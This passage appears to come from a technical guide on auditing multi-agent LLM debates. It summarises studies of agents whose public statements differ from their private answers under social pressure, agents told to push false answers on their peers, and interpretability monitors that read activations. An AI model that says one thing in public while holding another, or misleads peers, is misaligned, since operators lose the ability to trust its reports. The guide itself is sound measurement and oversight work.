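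### Checking the facts behind an answer

An operator can make this check without special software. Before the discussion, the operator lists the facts given to each agent and marks those that could change the answer. After the discussion, the operator checks which of the marked facts appear in the final messages, gives the missing ones back to the agents, and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the omissions probably didn't matter for this question. If it changes, the agents had agreed without something they needed. As a control, the operator should also ask again without adding the facts.

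To prevent the loss, the software can attach the full list of facts to every prompt. Wan and colleagues suggested a shared record of this kind but did not test it. The HiddenBench result for agents that stated all their facts at the start suggests that such a record would help, at least when the list is short enough for agents to use.

A shared list can also spread errors. In the medical experiments in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, showing agents a shared briefing before they discussed their private facts helped little when the briefing was accurate and hurt when it contained false information. Another procedure worked better. It first compares the agents' private facts to find an unreliable source, then removes claims from the briefing that the remaining sources don't support. This improved accuracy in all 21 combinations of model and question set, by an average of 17.6% relative to ordinary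 discussion. Most of those tests had exactly one unreliable agent, which is what the procedure was designed to look for. With several unreliable agents, accuracy was lower, but the procedure still raised it from 45.2% to 60.8%.

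## How to compare what agents say with what they answer in private and represent internally

Agents may have compatible reasons and all the relevant facts, yet still state an answer that they would not give if asked alone. An operator can look for an agent's position in four places:

- The agreement it declares, for example by writing "I strongly agree" or choosing that label on a form.
- The position its text supports, as judged by someone who reads the message without the label.
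- Its private answer, which it gives in a separate query that no peer will see.
- Information in its internal activations, the numbers a model calculates as it processes text.

What agents say, what they answer in private and what they represent internally can all differ. In one debate, two models rejected the statement that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The second model challenged two of the first model's reasons but labelled its reply "strongly agree". The first accepted both corrections and kept its answer, but labelled its own reply "leaning agree". Declared agreement fell, although the models had never disagreed about the question.

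### Declared agreement and actual positions

The example comes from *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, in which Chen Qian had committees of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used different GPT-5.6 models, and some mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers.

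Every model first answered alone. In each later turn, it replied to one message from a peer, rated its agreement with that message on a four-level scale, and gave its current answer and reasons. The other models saw only the reply. The prompt instructed the model to seek common ground in friendly turns, and to test each position and not agree without a substantive reason in hostile turns. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone.

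The tone of the instructions had a large effect on declared agreement. Across the six kinds of committee, models declared strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 64.7% to 92.4% under neutral ones and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Under hostile instructions, pairs of identical models mostly moved to "leaning agree", while pairs of models from different developers chose "leaning disagree" in 43.7% of replies. Models declared strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

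The labels mostly matched the text. A separate model, which was given neither the label nor the tone instruction, gave the same rating in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases. It rated nearly all the replies labeled "strong agreement" the same way, but also rated about a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement.

The models' answers changed much less than their declared agreement. In two-member debates, models switched options in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and in their last turn they held their initial option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases. They switched most often when a peer had objected and they then declared strong agreement with the objection. GPT-only pairs switched every time this happened and mixed pairs 55% of the time, but each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer.

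Staged disagreement had little effect on answers either. Qian privately instructed one model in a mixed pair to oppose its peer's conclusion. The share of the peer's replies labelled "leaning disagree" rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the peer changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The opposition did weaken Qwen's support for its own earlier reasoning, which it rated 6.76 on a seven-point scale after neutral filler and 5.54 after the opposing argument. Comparing only the chosen options can therefore miss a change in how strongly a model endorses its reasons.

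The set-up may have made the answers more stable, because the prompts showed each model its own initial answer. Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% when the prompt also contained its earlier answer. Qian attributes this increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate.

### Why factual answers changed more often

In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, agents changed about half their answers after reading their peers' reasoning. Qian's rates are much lower, but the two studies differ in almost every respect, so their results don't contradict each other.

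A model that reconsiders a factual question may find a mistake in its first answer, but an opinion question has no correct answer, so the model may repeat its usual view. The GPT-4o figures also cover only questions on which the agents initially disagreed, whereas Qian included questions on which the whole committee agreed from the start.

The prompts also differed. The GPT-4o agents received prompts to reconsider, which changed many answers even without peers, whereas Qian asked models to respond to a peer's argument. Qian also used newer models that reason before answering. The two studies can't show how much each of these differences matters.

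### How to ask an agent in private

The models in Qian's committees never saw one another's recorded options, but each gave its option in the same response as its public reply. A private query separates the two. After a round, the software rebuilds the agent's prompt, including its role, its facts and its peers' messages. It then adds a request for only the agent's own answer, with a note that no other agent will see it. The software saves the response but leaves it out of all later prompts, so the measurement doesn't affect the discussion. A query at round 0 records each agent's starting answer.

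If the operator saved the full record and the model is still available, the private query can be run after the discussion ends. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, rebuilt 8,840 private queries from saved logs, and every one matched the original exactly.

Their experiments also show why the wording of the private query matters. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, while up to three of them followed instructions to argue for a false answer. The original private query told the other agents to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, which they might have taken as a request to summarise what the group had said. The researchers therefore asked the same agents differently worded queries at the same points. The table shows the results after the final round of discussions with three misleading agents.

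| What the query asked for | False answers |
|---|---|
| An answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes is correct | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages labelled like everyone else's | 53.9% |
| The answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

Most of the false answers therefore did more than summarize the group's conclusion, though the effect of the wording varied between models. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma-4 but left it almost unchanged for Mistral-Small. In 13.7% of cases, an agent gave the true answer as its own while reporting that the group had settled on the false one. A query should specify whether the agent is to give its own answer or the group's.

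When agents speak in turn, an agent may defend the true answer early in a round and then be persuaded of a false one by a later speaker. A private query at the end of the round would make it look as if the agent had concealed the false answer when it spoke. To avoid this, the operator can query the first speaker just before the round and the last speaker just after it, so that no other message comes between an agent's public statement and its private answer. This made little difference to the results of Huang and colleagues, but it could matter in a shorter discussion, where a larger share of the changes happen within a round.

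Asking for the public and private answers in one response takes fewer model calls than asking separately, but it can change the result. Mansuri and colleagues tried both methods in their study of withholding. Private answers were less likely to have moved to the majority's side in joint responses, so more of the same behaviour counted as withholding and less as a change of mind. This may be because putting a "private" line next to a "public" line suggests that the two should differ.

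Some differences will also arise by chance. If an agent chooses D 80% of the time and C otherwise, two separate responses will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if the audience has no effect. The operator should therefore ask the private question twice and count how often the two answers differ. Only a higher rate of difference between public and private answers suggests that the audience matters.

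### What public and private answers show

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, compared public and private answers with and without social pressure. They had two copies of a model discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a manuscript. Before each public message, the agent gave its decision off the record. In the baseline, where the prompt described only the agents' roles, the public and off-the-record decisions of the agent under study differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt also gave that agent a reason to please the other, such as an obligation to a sponsor, the rate rose to about 40%.

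Across the ten models, the rate under this pressure ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Background that strengthened the agent's own position left the rate close to the baseline, so longer prompts alone don't explain the increase. The decisions had no correct answers, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the off-the-record responses as true beliefs. A prompt that describes career pressure and then promises confidentiality may lead a model to write a private objection because one fits the story.

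Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With three misleading agents in the group, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their public messages. Agents that gave the false answer in private usually hedged in public or didn't address the claim. Part of the gap may exist because the chat didn't require agents to state an answer, and the model that labelled the messages could have missed implicit endorsements. Still, the private answers were often wrong, so an operator shouldn't assume they are more accurate than public ones.

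Other studies ask for the private answer only before the agents have any contact. If an agent's later public statement differs, the agent may be concealing its answer or may have changed it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), for example, 16 of 20 agents received a private objection to a policy, and 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, didn't oppose it in public. The prompt told these agents to fit in and suggested that most people supported the policy. When the prompt did neither, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, the study counted neutral statements as conformity, used keywords to classify statements, and didn't ask the agents again after the discussion what they thought of the policy.

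In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether initial private answers can repair a group's decision. Four copies of a model decided 480 cases, such as whether to approve a transaction or remove a post. The copies then saw invented comments that hinted at the group's preference without stating it. Accuracy fell for all nine models, from 77.6% to 61.2% for Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

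When the agents instead saw both the comments and their peers' recorded private decisions, the two models scored 78.2% and 77.1%. Seven of the nine models came within about one point of their original accuracy, and an eighth within two. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than with the comments alone. The private decisions mostly undid the harm from the comments but did not make the agents more accurate than they were at the start. An operator who had saved the initial answers could have used those instead.

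### Reading activations

A private answer is still text that a model writes in response to a prompt. Researchers with access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also examine what it calculates before it writes.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or word fragment, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every possible next word or fragment.

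The Jacobian lens estimates which words the list is leading towards at an earlier layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the method. It measures how a small change in each number at that layer would change the numbers at the last layer, and averages these effects over many texts. The averages form a table J, which translates the earlier list, h, into an estimate of its final form. The lens then applies the model's own conversion to words:

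scores = W · norm(J h),

where norm is a rescaling step and W is the table that turns the final list into word scores. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the earlier list as if it were already final.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used the lens to study agents that give in to a majority. The agents were asked two-step factual questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" An agent that answers "Madrid" has presumably worked out "Spain" first, but nobody writes that word. Three scripted peers then all answer "Rome", and the agent answers again.

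Just before the agent's second answer, the researchers checked in each selected layer whether "Spain" was among the lens's 100 highest-scoring fragments, out of at least 128,000. They calculated the share of layers where it was, then subtracted the same share for an unrelated country. If "Spain" makes the top 100 in six of eight layers and the unrelated country in none, the reading is 0.75. The researchers used separate questions to choose the layers and question types, and recorded their main predictions before the test.

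The table shows how often agents that first answered correctly gave in, and the average readings for those that did. In the last two rows, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in | 8% | 25% | 39% | 90% |
| Original middle step, Jacobian lens | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
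| Original middle step, logit lens | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gave in, earlier answer hidden | 89% | 36% | 73% | 71% |
| Original middle step, Jacobian lens, earlier answer hidden | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the peers' answer still represented the middle step of their original one, while Llama's reading was close to zero. The agents might have recovered "Spain" from the word "Madrid" in their own earlier answer, so the researchers hid that answer. The middle step was then readable in all four models, so a model can work it out from the question alone while stating something else.

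Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often agents gave in, with the largest change in Qwen3.5-4B. As in Qian's debates, agents may anchor on an answer they can see. Operators should record whether the prompts show agents their own earlier answers, and keep this the same in any comparison.

### Failed and exploratory results

Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer itself, a multiple-choice letter. To test the method, they ordered agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own choice. The reading ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases. Because the method couldn't detect a difference they had created deliberately, they switched to reading the middle step. A planned extension to questions whose middle step is a person also failed its preliminary checks.

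The readings depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 fragments instead of the top 100, they fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other models. The advantage over the logit lens is also less general than it appears in the table. When the researchers compared the ranks directly, without a cut-off, the advantage remained in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma.

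An exploratory test pushed the activations of agents that had given in towards the original middle step. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for pushes towards an unrelated one. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The middle step can therefore influence the answer in the Qwen models, although the evidence for the larger one is weak.

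The researchers also ran free discussions among three copies of each model. Llama was the only model in which enough agents gave up a right answer to allow analysis. These 29 agents had an average internal reading of 0.20, well above the 0.03 with scripted peers. After the first exchange, a vote based on activations was 2 to 8 points less accurate than a vote on the stated answers in every model. The activation-based vote was more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated answers had become much less accurate for reasons the researchers could not explain.

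### What "still represented" does not show

Finding "Spain" in an agent's internal representations does not show that the agent believes the answer is Madrid, because the model may work out the country whenever it reads the question, whatever answer it then gives. A person who had just accepted "Rome" might likewise still think of Spain on hearing the question again. The control with the hidden answer makes this explanation more plausible, because "Spain" need not be left over from an earlier opinion.

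Agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind their peers' answer, so the activations did not favour only one side. The readings for that step were 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. Ni and Zou use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, and explicitly not a belief.

The readings also don't show that the agents intended to conceal anything. The agents had to complete a short statement, which left no room to explain a disagreement. Asking them privately could have shown whether they would still answer "Madrid", but the study compares activations only with stated answers.

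A low reading is not evidence that an agent sincerely changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. The order gave them no reason to think the answer was right. The reading may fall because an agent that knows what it must write doesn't work out its own answer.

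### What an operator can measure

An operator can compare a closed model's declared agreement, the position expressed in its text and its private answers, because all three require only prompts and responses. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues included closed models from several companies in their tests. Only some providers also report the probabilities of answer options.

Reading activations requires access to the weights and a lens fitted to the model, and the result can depend heavily on the fit. For Gemma, a lens fitted to the model before it was trained to follow instructions gave a reading of about 0.11 instead of 0.24. Developers can examine their own closed models this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough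 to be a primary line of defense.

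## How to test whether the outcome is stable and its confidence informative

The checks so far examine one discussion at a time, but a second discussion of the same question, with the same agents and prompts, may end on a different answer. An operator can test consistency by asking one agent again, tracking a group's answer across rounds, or rerunning the whole discussion. The agents' stated confidence takes less computation to collect than repeated runs, but it is only useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

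### Asking one agent again

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data and decided whether financial returns were predictable. Each agent worked alone and analysed the same sample three times. For the three stronger models, all three conclusions matched on 70% to 85% of samples, both for the 20 samples with no real effect and for the 20 with a weak one. For Qwen3-32B, they matched on 45% of the samples with no effect and 15% of those with a weak effect. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so Qwen's conclusions on the weak-effect samples were no more repeatable than chance.

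Repeated runs are needed even when the random seed is fixed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that vLLM, a program widely used to run open models, can produce different output from the same seed when it processes requests in batches. If the seed did make the output repeatable, it would hide the variation that the operator wants to measure.

### Following an answer across rounds

Two agents can be right equally often during a conversation although one slips early and the other late. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, proposed a score that treats these cases differently. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and challenged it for eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this." Their position-weighted consistency score is

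s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …,

where each s is 1 if the model gives the right answer in that round and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a number between 0 and ½. With γ = 0.4, four rounds have weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. A model that is wrong only in the last round scores 1.56, while one that is wrong only in the first scores 0.624, although both are right 75% of the time.

GPT-4o had the highest average score (1.69) and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest (1.25). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial accuracy, at 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-ups, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The models were more stable when the researchers repeated one challenge than when they varied it, so a test that only repeats one follow-up may overstate stability.

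This weighting makes sense for a chatbot whose user may act on an early reply. It suits group discussions poorly, because the final vote usually depends on the last round. Since γ is below ½, the first round counts for more than all the later ones together. A model that is right in the first round and wrong in every later one scores higher (1) than a model that errs once and then stays right (0.624). An operator could reverse the weights, or just report the first round in which the group's answer changed and how many rounds it has stayed the same since.

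### Deciding when agreement will last

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 in one round and 13, 17 and 13 in the next. A system that stopped at the first majority would return the wrong answer, 17. The paper's protocol, Aegean, can require agreement to persist over a "stability horizon" before committing to an answer.

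The number of rounds needed depends on the questions and the models. The groups converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school word problems, 2.3 on MMLU and 4.1 on AIME competition mathematics. After one exchange on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of Aegean's successive answers never falls. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions can always match the best of them, but many agents can't. In the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, when only one agent had the right answer, it nearly always gave that answer up after reading its peers' reasoning. Persistent agreement therefore shows that the agents have stopped changing their answers, but the answer they settled on may be wrong.

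In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) uses a statistical rule to decide when to stop a debate. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The software calculates how many times as likely that score is if the agents have usefully converged than if they have not, and multiplies the ratios from successive rounds. With a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the debate stops when the product reaches 19, which indicates useful convergence, or 1/19, which indicates its absence. In one of the simulated settings, a score of 0.85 is about 111 times as likely after useful convergence, so one round is enough. A score of 0.65 is about 4.5 times as likely, so the rule needs two such rounds (4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20).

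Morandi tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On grade-school word problems, it stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and scored 97.0%, compared with 99.0% for five fixed rounds, with about a quarter as many model calls. On MMLU, the judge gave nearly the same scores to agreement on right and wrong answers. The product rarely reached either limit, so 99.5% of the discussions ran to the maximum of eight rounds. Accuracy was about the same as with five rounds, at 2.1 times the cost. An operator can check for this problem in advance by comparing the judge's scores for agreement on right and wrong answers to test questions. If they barely differ, the scores can't show when to stop.

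### Running the whole discussion again

Rerunning only the last round would preserve whatever happened earlier, so each repetition should start with new round 0 answers. A simple test has three parts:

1. Run the discussion ten times without changing anything.
2. Run it ten more times with the speaking order shuffled. If the agents answer at the same time, shuffle the order in which the prompt lists their responses.
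3. Run it ten more times with different wordings of the question, after a person has checked that they all mean the same thing.

For each part of the test, the operator reports the share of all runs that gave the most common group answer, including runs that produced no answer in the total. Reporting the parts separately shows whether the answer varies even when nothing is changed or depends on the order or wording.

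If seven of the ten unchanged runs return D, the best estimate is that D would win 70% of such discussions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 89%. This interval is slightly optimistic because the operator chose D after seeing that it was the most common answer. If two answers each won half of such discussions, one of them would win at least seven of ten runs 34% of the time. With 70 out of 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. Ten runs are enough to expose a very unstable answer, but even ten matching results are compatible with a true share as low as about 72%.

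Comparisons between the parts are just as rough. If D wins all ten unchanged runs but only six of the reworded ones, the wording may matter. However, a difference this large would arise about 9% of the time even if the wording had no effect.

A stable answer can also be wrong, because repetition averages out random mistakes but not those that all the runs share. To measure how often stable answers are right, the operator can run the same test on questions with known answers. If the group gives the same answer in all ten runs for each of 50 questions, and 40 of those answers are right, then a unanimous result on a similar question suggests about an 80% chance that the answer is right.

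### Experiments that repeat whole discussions

Few studies repeat whole discussions and report how often the same question gets the same answer. The most direct evidence comes from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026). Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The researchers ran about 20 discussions per condition.

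Discussions among five copies of GPT-4.1-mini diverged between identical runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers averaged the agents' preferences in each run and tracked the distance between these averages. In a health-care scenario, the fitted growth rates imply that this distance grew by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20 when the agents had no assigned roles, and about 2.5 when they had roles. In a group of different models without roles, it grew by a factor of five. Giving roles to the mixed group lowered that factor to about 2.4, so more variety among the agents didn't always make the group less stable.

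The researchers then ran Qwen2.5-7B on hardware and software that made exact reruns identical, and tried 20 rewordings or reformattings of each scenario that kept its meaning. The final decision often changed, even though nine of the versions differed from the original only in formatting. They report this as fragility, 1 minus the share of runs that gave the most common decision, so seven matching runs out of ten would give 0.3. Committees that voted without discussion were often less fragile. In the GPT experiments, showing agents only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 reduced divergence in all four scenarios tested. The scenarios have no correct answers, so these results don't show whether the more stable groups made better decisions.

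In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) show how a small change in one message can spread. They altered the model's internal numbers while it was choosing a token, by up to 100% of their overall size. When two tokens were almost tied, this changed the text within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of trials, but more than half of those changes came from the largest alterations. The rate was 3.7% for alterations of 10% or less. When one token was clearly ahead, the text never changed in 2,560 trials. The researchers continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end, and three reached a different decision. Because they selected these 15 cases, the result doesn't estimate how often such changes matter in ordinary use.

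Other studies repeat discussions but report only overall accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 63%, 65% and 54% in three runs of 100 questions. *When Debate Helps* repeats its debates with five random seeds and reports the average accuracy and its spread. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested all six speaking orders of a three-agent panel on six sets of questions. Accuracy varied between orders by 1.6 points on one set and by 8.0 points (73.2% to 81.2%) on another.

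Runs can have similar accuracy even when their answers aren't stable. If two runs each get 60 out of 100 questions right, they may be right on the same 60, or they may differ on as many as 80, with one run right and the other wrong on each.

Readers should also check what a study's random seeds control. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) averages its results over ten seeds, which determine how the questions are split between calibration and testing. Each question's discussion keeps a fixed seed. The 20 seeds in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) vary the training of a program that decides when to overturn a majority. Neither test shows whether the agents would reach the same answer if they repeated the discussion.

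### What a useful confidence score does

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy. Among answers given with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be right.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two right answers have confidence scores of 90 and 70, and two wrong ones have 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

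Confidence scores can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Agents that report 99 for every right answer and 98 for every wrong one have an AUROC of 1 but are badly calibrated if they are often wrong. Agents that are right 60% of the time and always report 60 are calibrated, but their scores don't help an operator decide which answers to check.

### What discussion does to confidence

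Ji's panel was three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acting as skeptic, advocate and domain expert. They judged whether a text supported a claim, first independently and then after reading one another's arguments. Their second-round confidence correlated at +0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only +0.10 with whether they were right. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a graded score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. The AUROC avoids this problem but was also low, rising from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. Judgments with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, while those at 0.9 or above were right about 58% of the time.

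Bertalanič and Fortuna found a more extreme case in *The Cost of Consensus*, which compared discussion with a no-peer control called isolated self-correction. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and revised their answers twice. The table shows the final results for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers.

| | Discussion | Isolated self-correction |
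|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (0–100) | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Average accuracy of the agents | 14.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy of the group's vote | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Confidence of right agents minus that of wrong agents | 1.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Average share of agents giving the most common answer | 42.3% | 55.2% |

The two conditions had almost the same average confidence, although agents in the discussion were right less than half as often. The overconfidence was present before the agents had any contact, when 95.6% of Ministral's scores were already 100. But discussion made the scores less informative. The gap in confidence between right and wrong agents was smaller after discussion than after self-correction for all three models on both sets of questions.

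This loss of accuracy was unusually large. On GSM-Hard, the other two models' votes were only about two points less accurate after discussion than after self-correction. The software also cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, so agents may have read incomplete calculations, which could have harmed Ministral in particular. On average, fewer than half the agents supported the most common answer, so the low agreement was a sign of trouble that didn't show up in the confidence scores.

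### Calibrating and combining confidence

Other studies report gains from using confidence, usually after calibrating it. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, used a separate set of questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts each agent's raw confidence into a better estimate of its accuracy. The agents then saw these estimates alongside each other's arguments. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on MMLU rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to 83.3% with them.

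When the two agents disagreed, the system picked one of their answers at random if it had no confidence scores, and took the more confident agent's answer if it did. This may explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because each agent's own final accuracy also improved. Llama scored 82.0% working alone, so the group with confidence scores beat its best member by only 1.3 points.

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) retested this method with pairs of open models on five sets of questions. It scored about 4 points higher than the better single agent on MMLU but 3 to 8 points lower on the other four sets, which included judging an author's stance and detecting hate speech. Ordinary debate produced nearly the same gains and losses, so sharing confidence made little difference in this retest.

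One paper's method keeps an agent's revised answer only if the agent's confidence rose by more than a set amount during the discussion. It then combines the two agents' confidence as odds. If both choose answer D with 80% confidence, each gives odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the agents have read each other's reasoning and may share errors, so the method raises the combined odds to a power that is below 1 when their evidence overlaps. With the median fitted power of 0.65, the odds become about 6 to 1, or 86%. If the agents disagree, the method chooses the more confident agent's answer and divides that agent's odds by the other's instead of multiplying them.

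Across 30 pairs of models, the combined confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the confidence from a single agent or from ordinary debate did. Adding the discount w reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 or 11 percentage points to about 6. The answers themselves were often no more accurate than the better agent's. The method needs questions with known answers to set its parameters, and Elahi and colleagues tested it only with two agents and one exchange.

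An operator can calculate confidence from the probabilities a model gives to the words it writes, instead of asking it for a score. How well this works may depend on the agent's role. In *The Confident Liar* by Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), one agent argued for an essay's grade and another criticised the argument. This confidence detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the agent arguing for the grade and 0.634 for the critic. Another model had identified the failures, which were faults in the reasoning, not wrong final grades.

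### Unanimity, speed and confidence as warning signs

An answer is worth checking when the agents don't all agree on it, but unanimity is a weak reason to skip the check. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B discuss questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects. On 23.9% of the questions where the agents initially disagreed, all three ended up choosing the same wrong answer. A system that acts whenever its agents agree would have acted on all of these wrong answers.

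The speed of agreement adds some information, because agents that already agree at round 0 can't have copied one another. Morandi's results suggest that early agreement is a useful signal on easy arithmetic, where groups that stopped almost immediately were still right 97% of the time. However, the MMLU results don't support extending this to other questions.

Raw confidence scores are of little use when nearly all are close to 100. They are more useful when agents give a probability for every option and the operator checks these probabilities against known answers. Wang and colleagues average the agents' probabilities and use test questions to find a cut-off that the right option exceeds about 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every option above the cut-off and acts only if exactly one remains. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 and the averages for three options are 0.70, 0.25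 and 0.05. Two options remain, so a person decides, even if all three agents ranked the first option highest.

In the final round, this rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. Simpler cut-offs on the highest average probability caught a similar share. The more elaborate rule also guarantees that the remaining options include the right one at least 95% of the time on average, if the new questions resemble the test questions and the operator fixes the number of rounds in advance rather than stopping as soon as one option remains.

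When the system stopped this way before the final round, its answers were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. This was up to 22.1 percentage points better than stopping when the agents agreed, because the system left the harder questions to people. A rule that flags every answer would catch every error, so an operator should also count how many right answers the rule sends for review.

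## How to combine the checks and choose the final answer

After running these checks, an operator needs a rule for using the results to choose the final answer. The audit below is invented, but its figures resemble those in the studies described so far. Three copies of a model answer 200 test questions with known answers, discuss each question and answer again.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
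|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 140 | 142 |
| All three agents right | 80 | 136 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 20 | 34 |
| Correlation between the agents' errors | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Effective independent voters | 1.88 | 1.07 |

The discussion caused 8 collapses and 10 corrections, a net gain of two questions. If collapses and corrections were equally likely, 18 changes would split at least this unevenly about 81% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance. In the no-peer control, the majority was right on 143 questions. There is no sign that reading one another's messages helped the agents, so an operator who only needs an answer could take the initial vote and skip the discussion.

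Agreement rose much more than accuracy. The agents were unanimous on 100 questions before the discussion and 170 after it, but their unanimous answers were right 80% of the time both times. If the final answers were independent and each agent were right 71% of the time, the two-option calculation used earlier for juries would give a unanimous answer about a 94% chance of being right. The operator should therefore have 80% confidence in a unanimous answer, whether the agents reached it before or after the discussion.

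The formula in the section on influence gives the fall in effective voters, from 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 1.88 to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.07. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the general version, N / (1 + (N − 1)c), for N agents with correlation c. With a correlation of 0.3, nine agents count as 2.65 effective voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that adding agents to such a group cannot raise the number of effective voters above a ceiling, which here is 1/0.3, or 3.33.

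The number of independent voters a group is worth doesn't predict its majority's accuracy. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example. Suppose the agents in a very large group are each right 70% of the time. On 30% of questions they all copy one answer, and on the rest they answer independently. Their correlation is 0.3, so they are worth 3.33 independent voters, but their majority is right on 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 100% = 91% of the questions. The majority of three independent voters would be right on only 78.4%. The operator should therefore measure the majority's accuracy directly.

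### If each agent has different evidence

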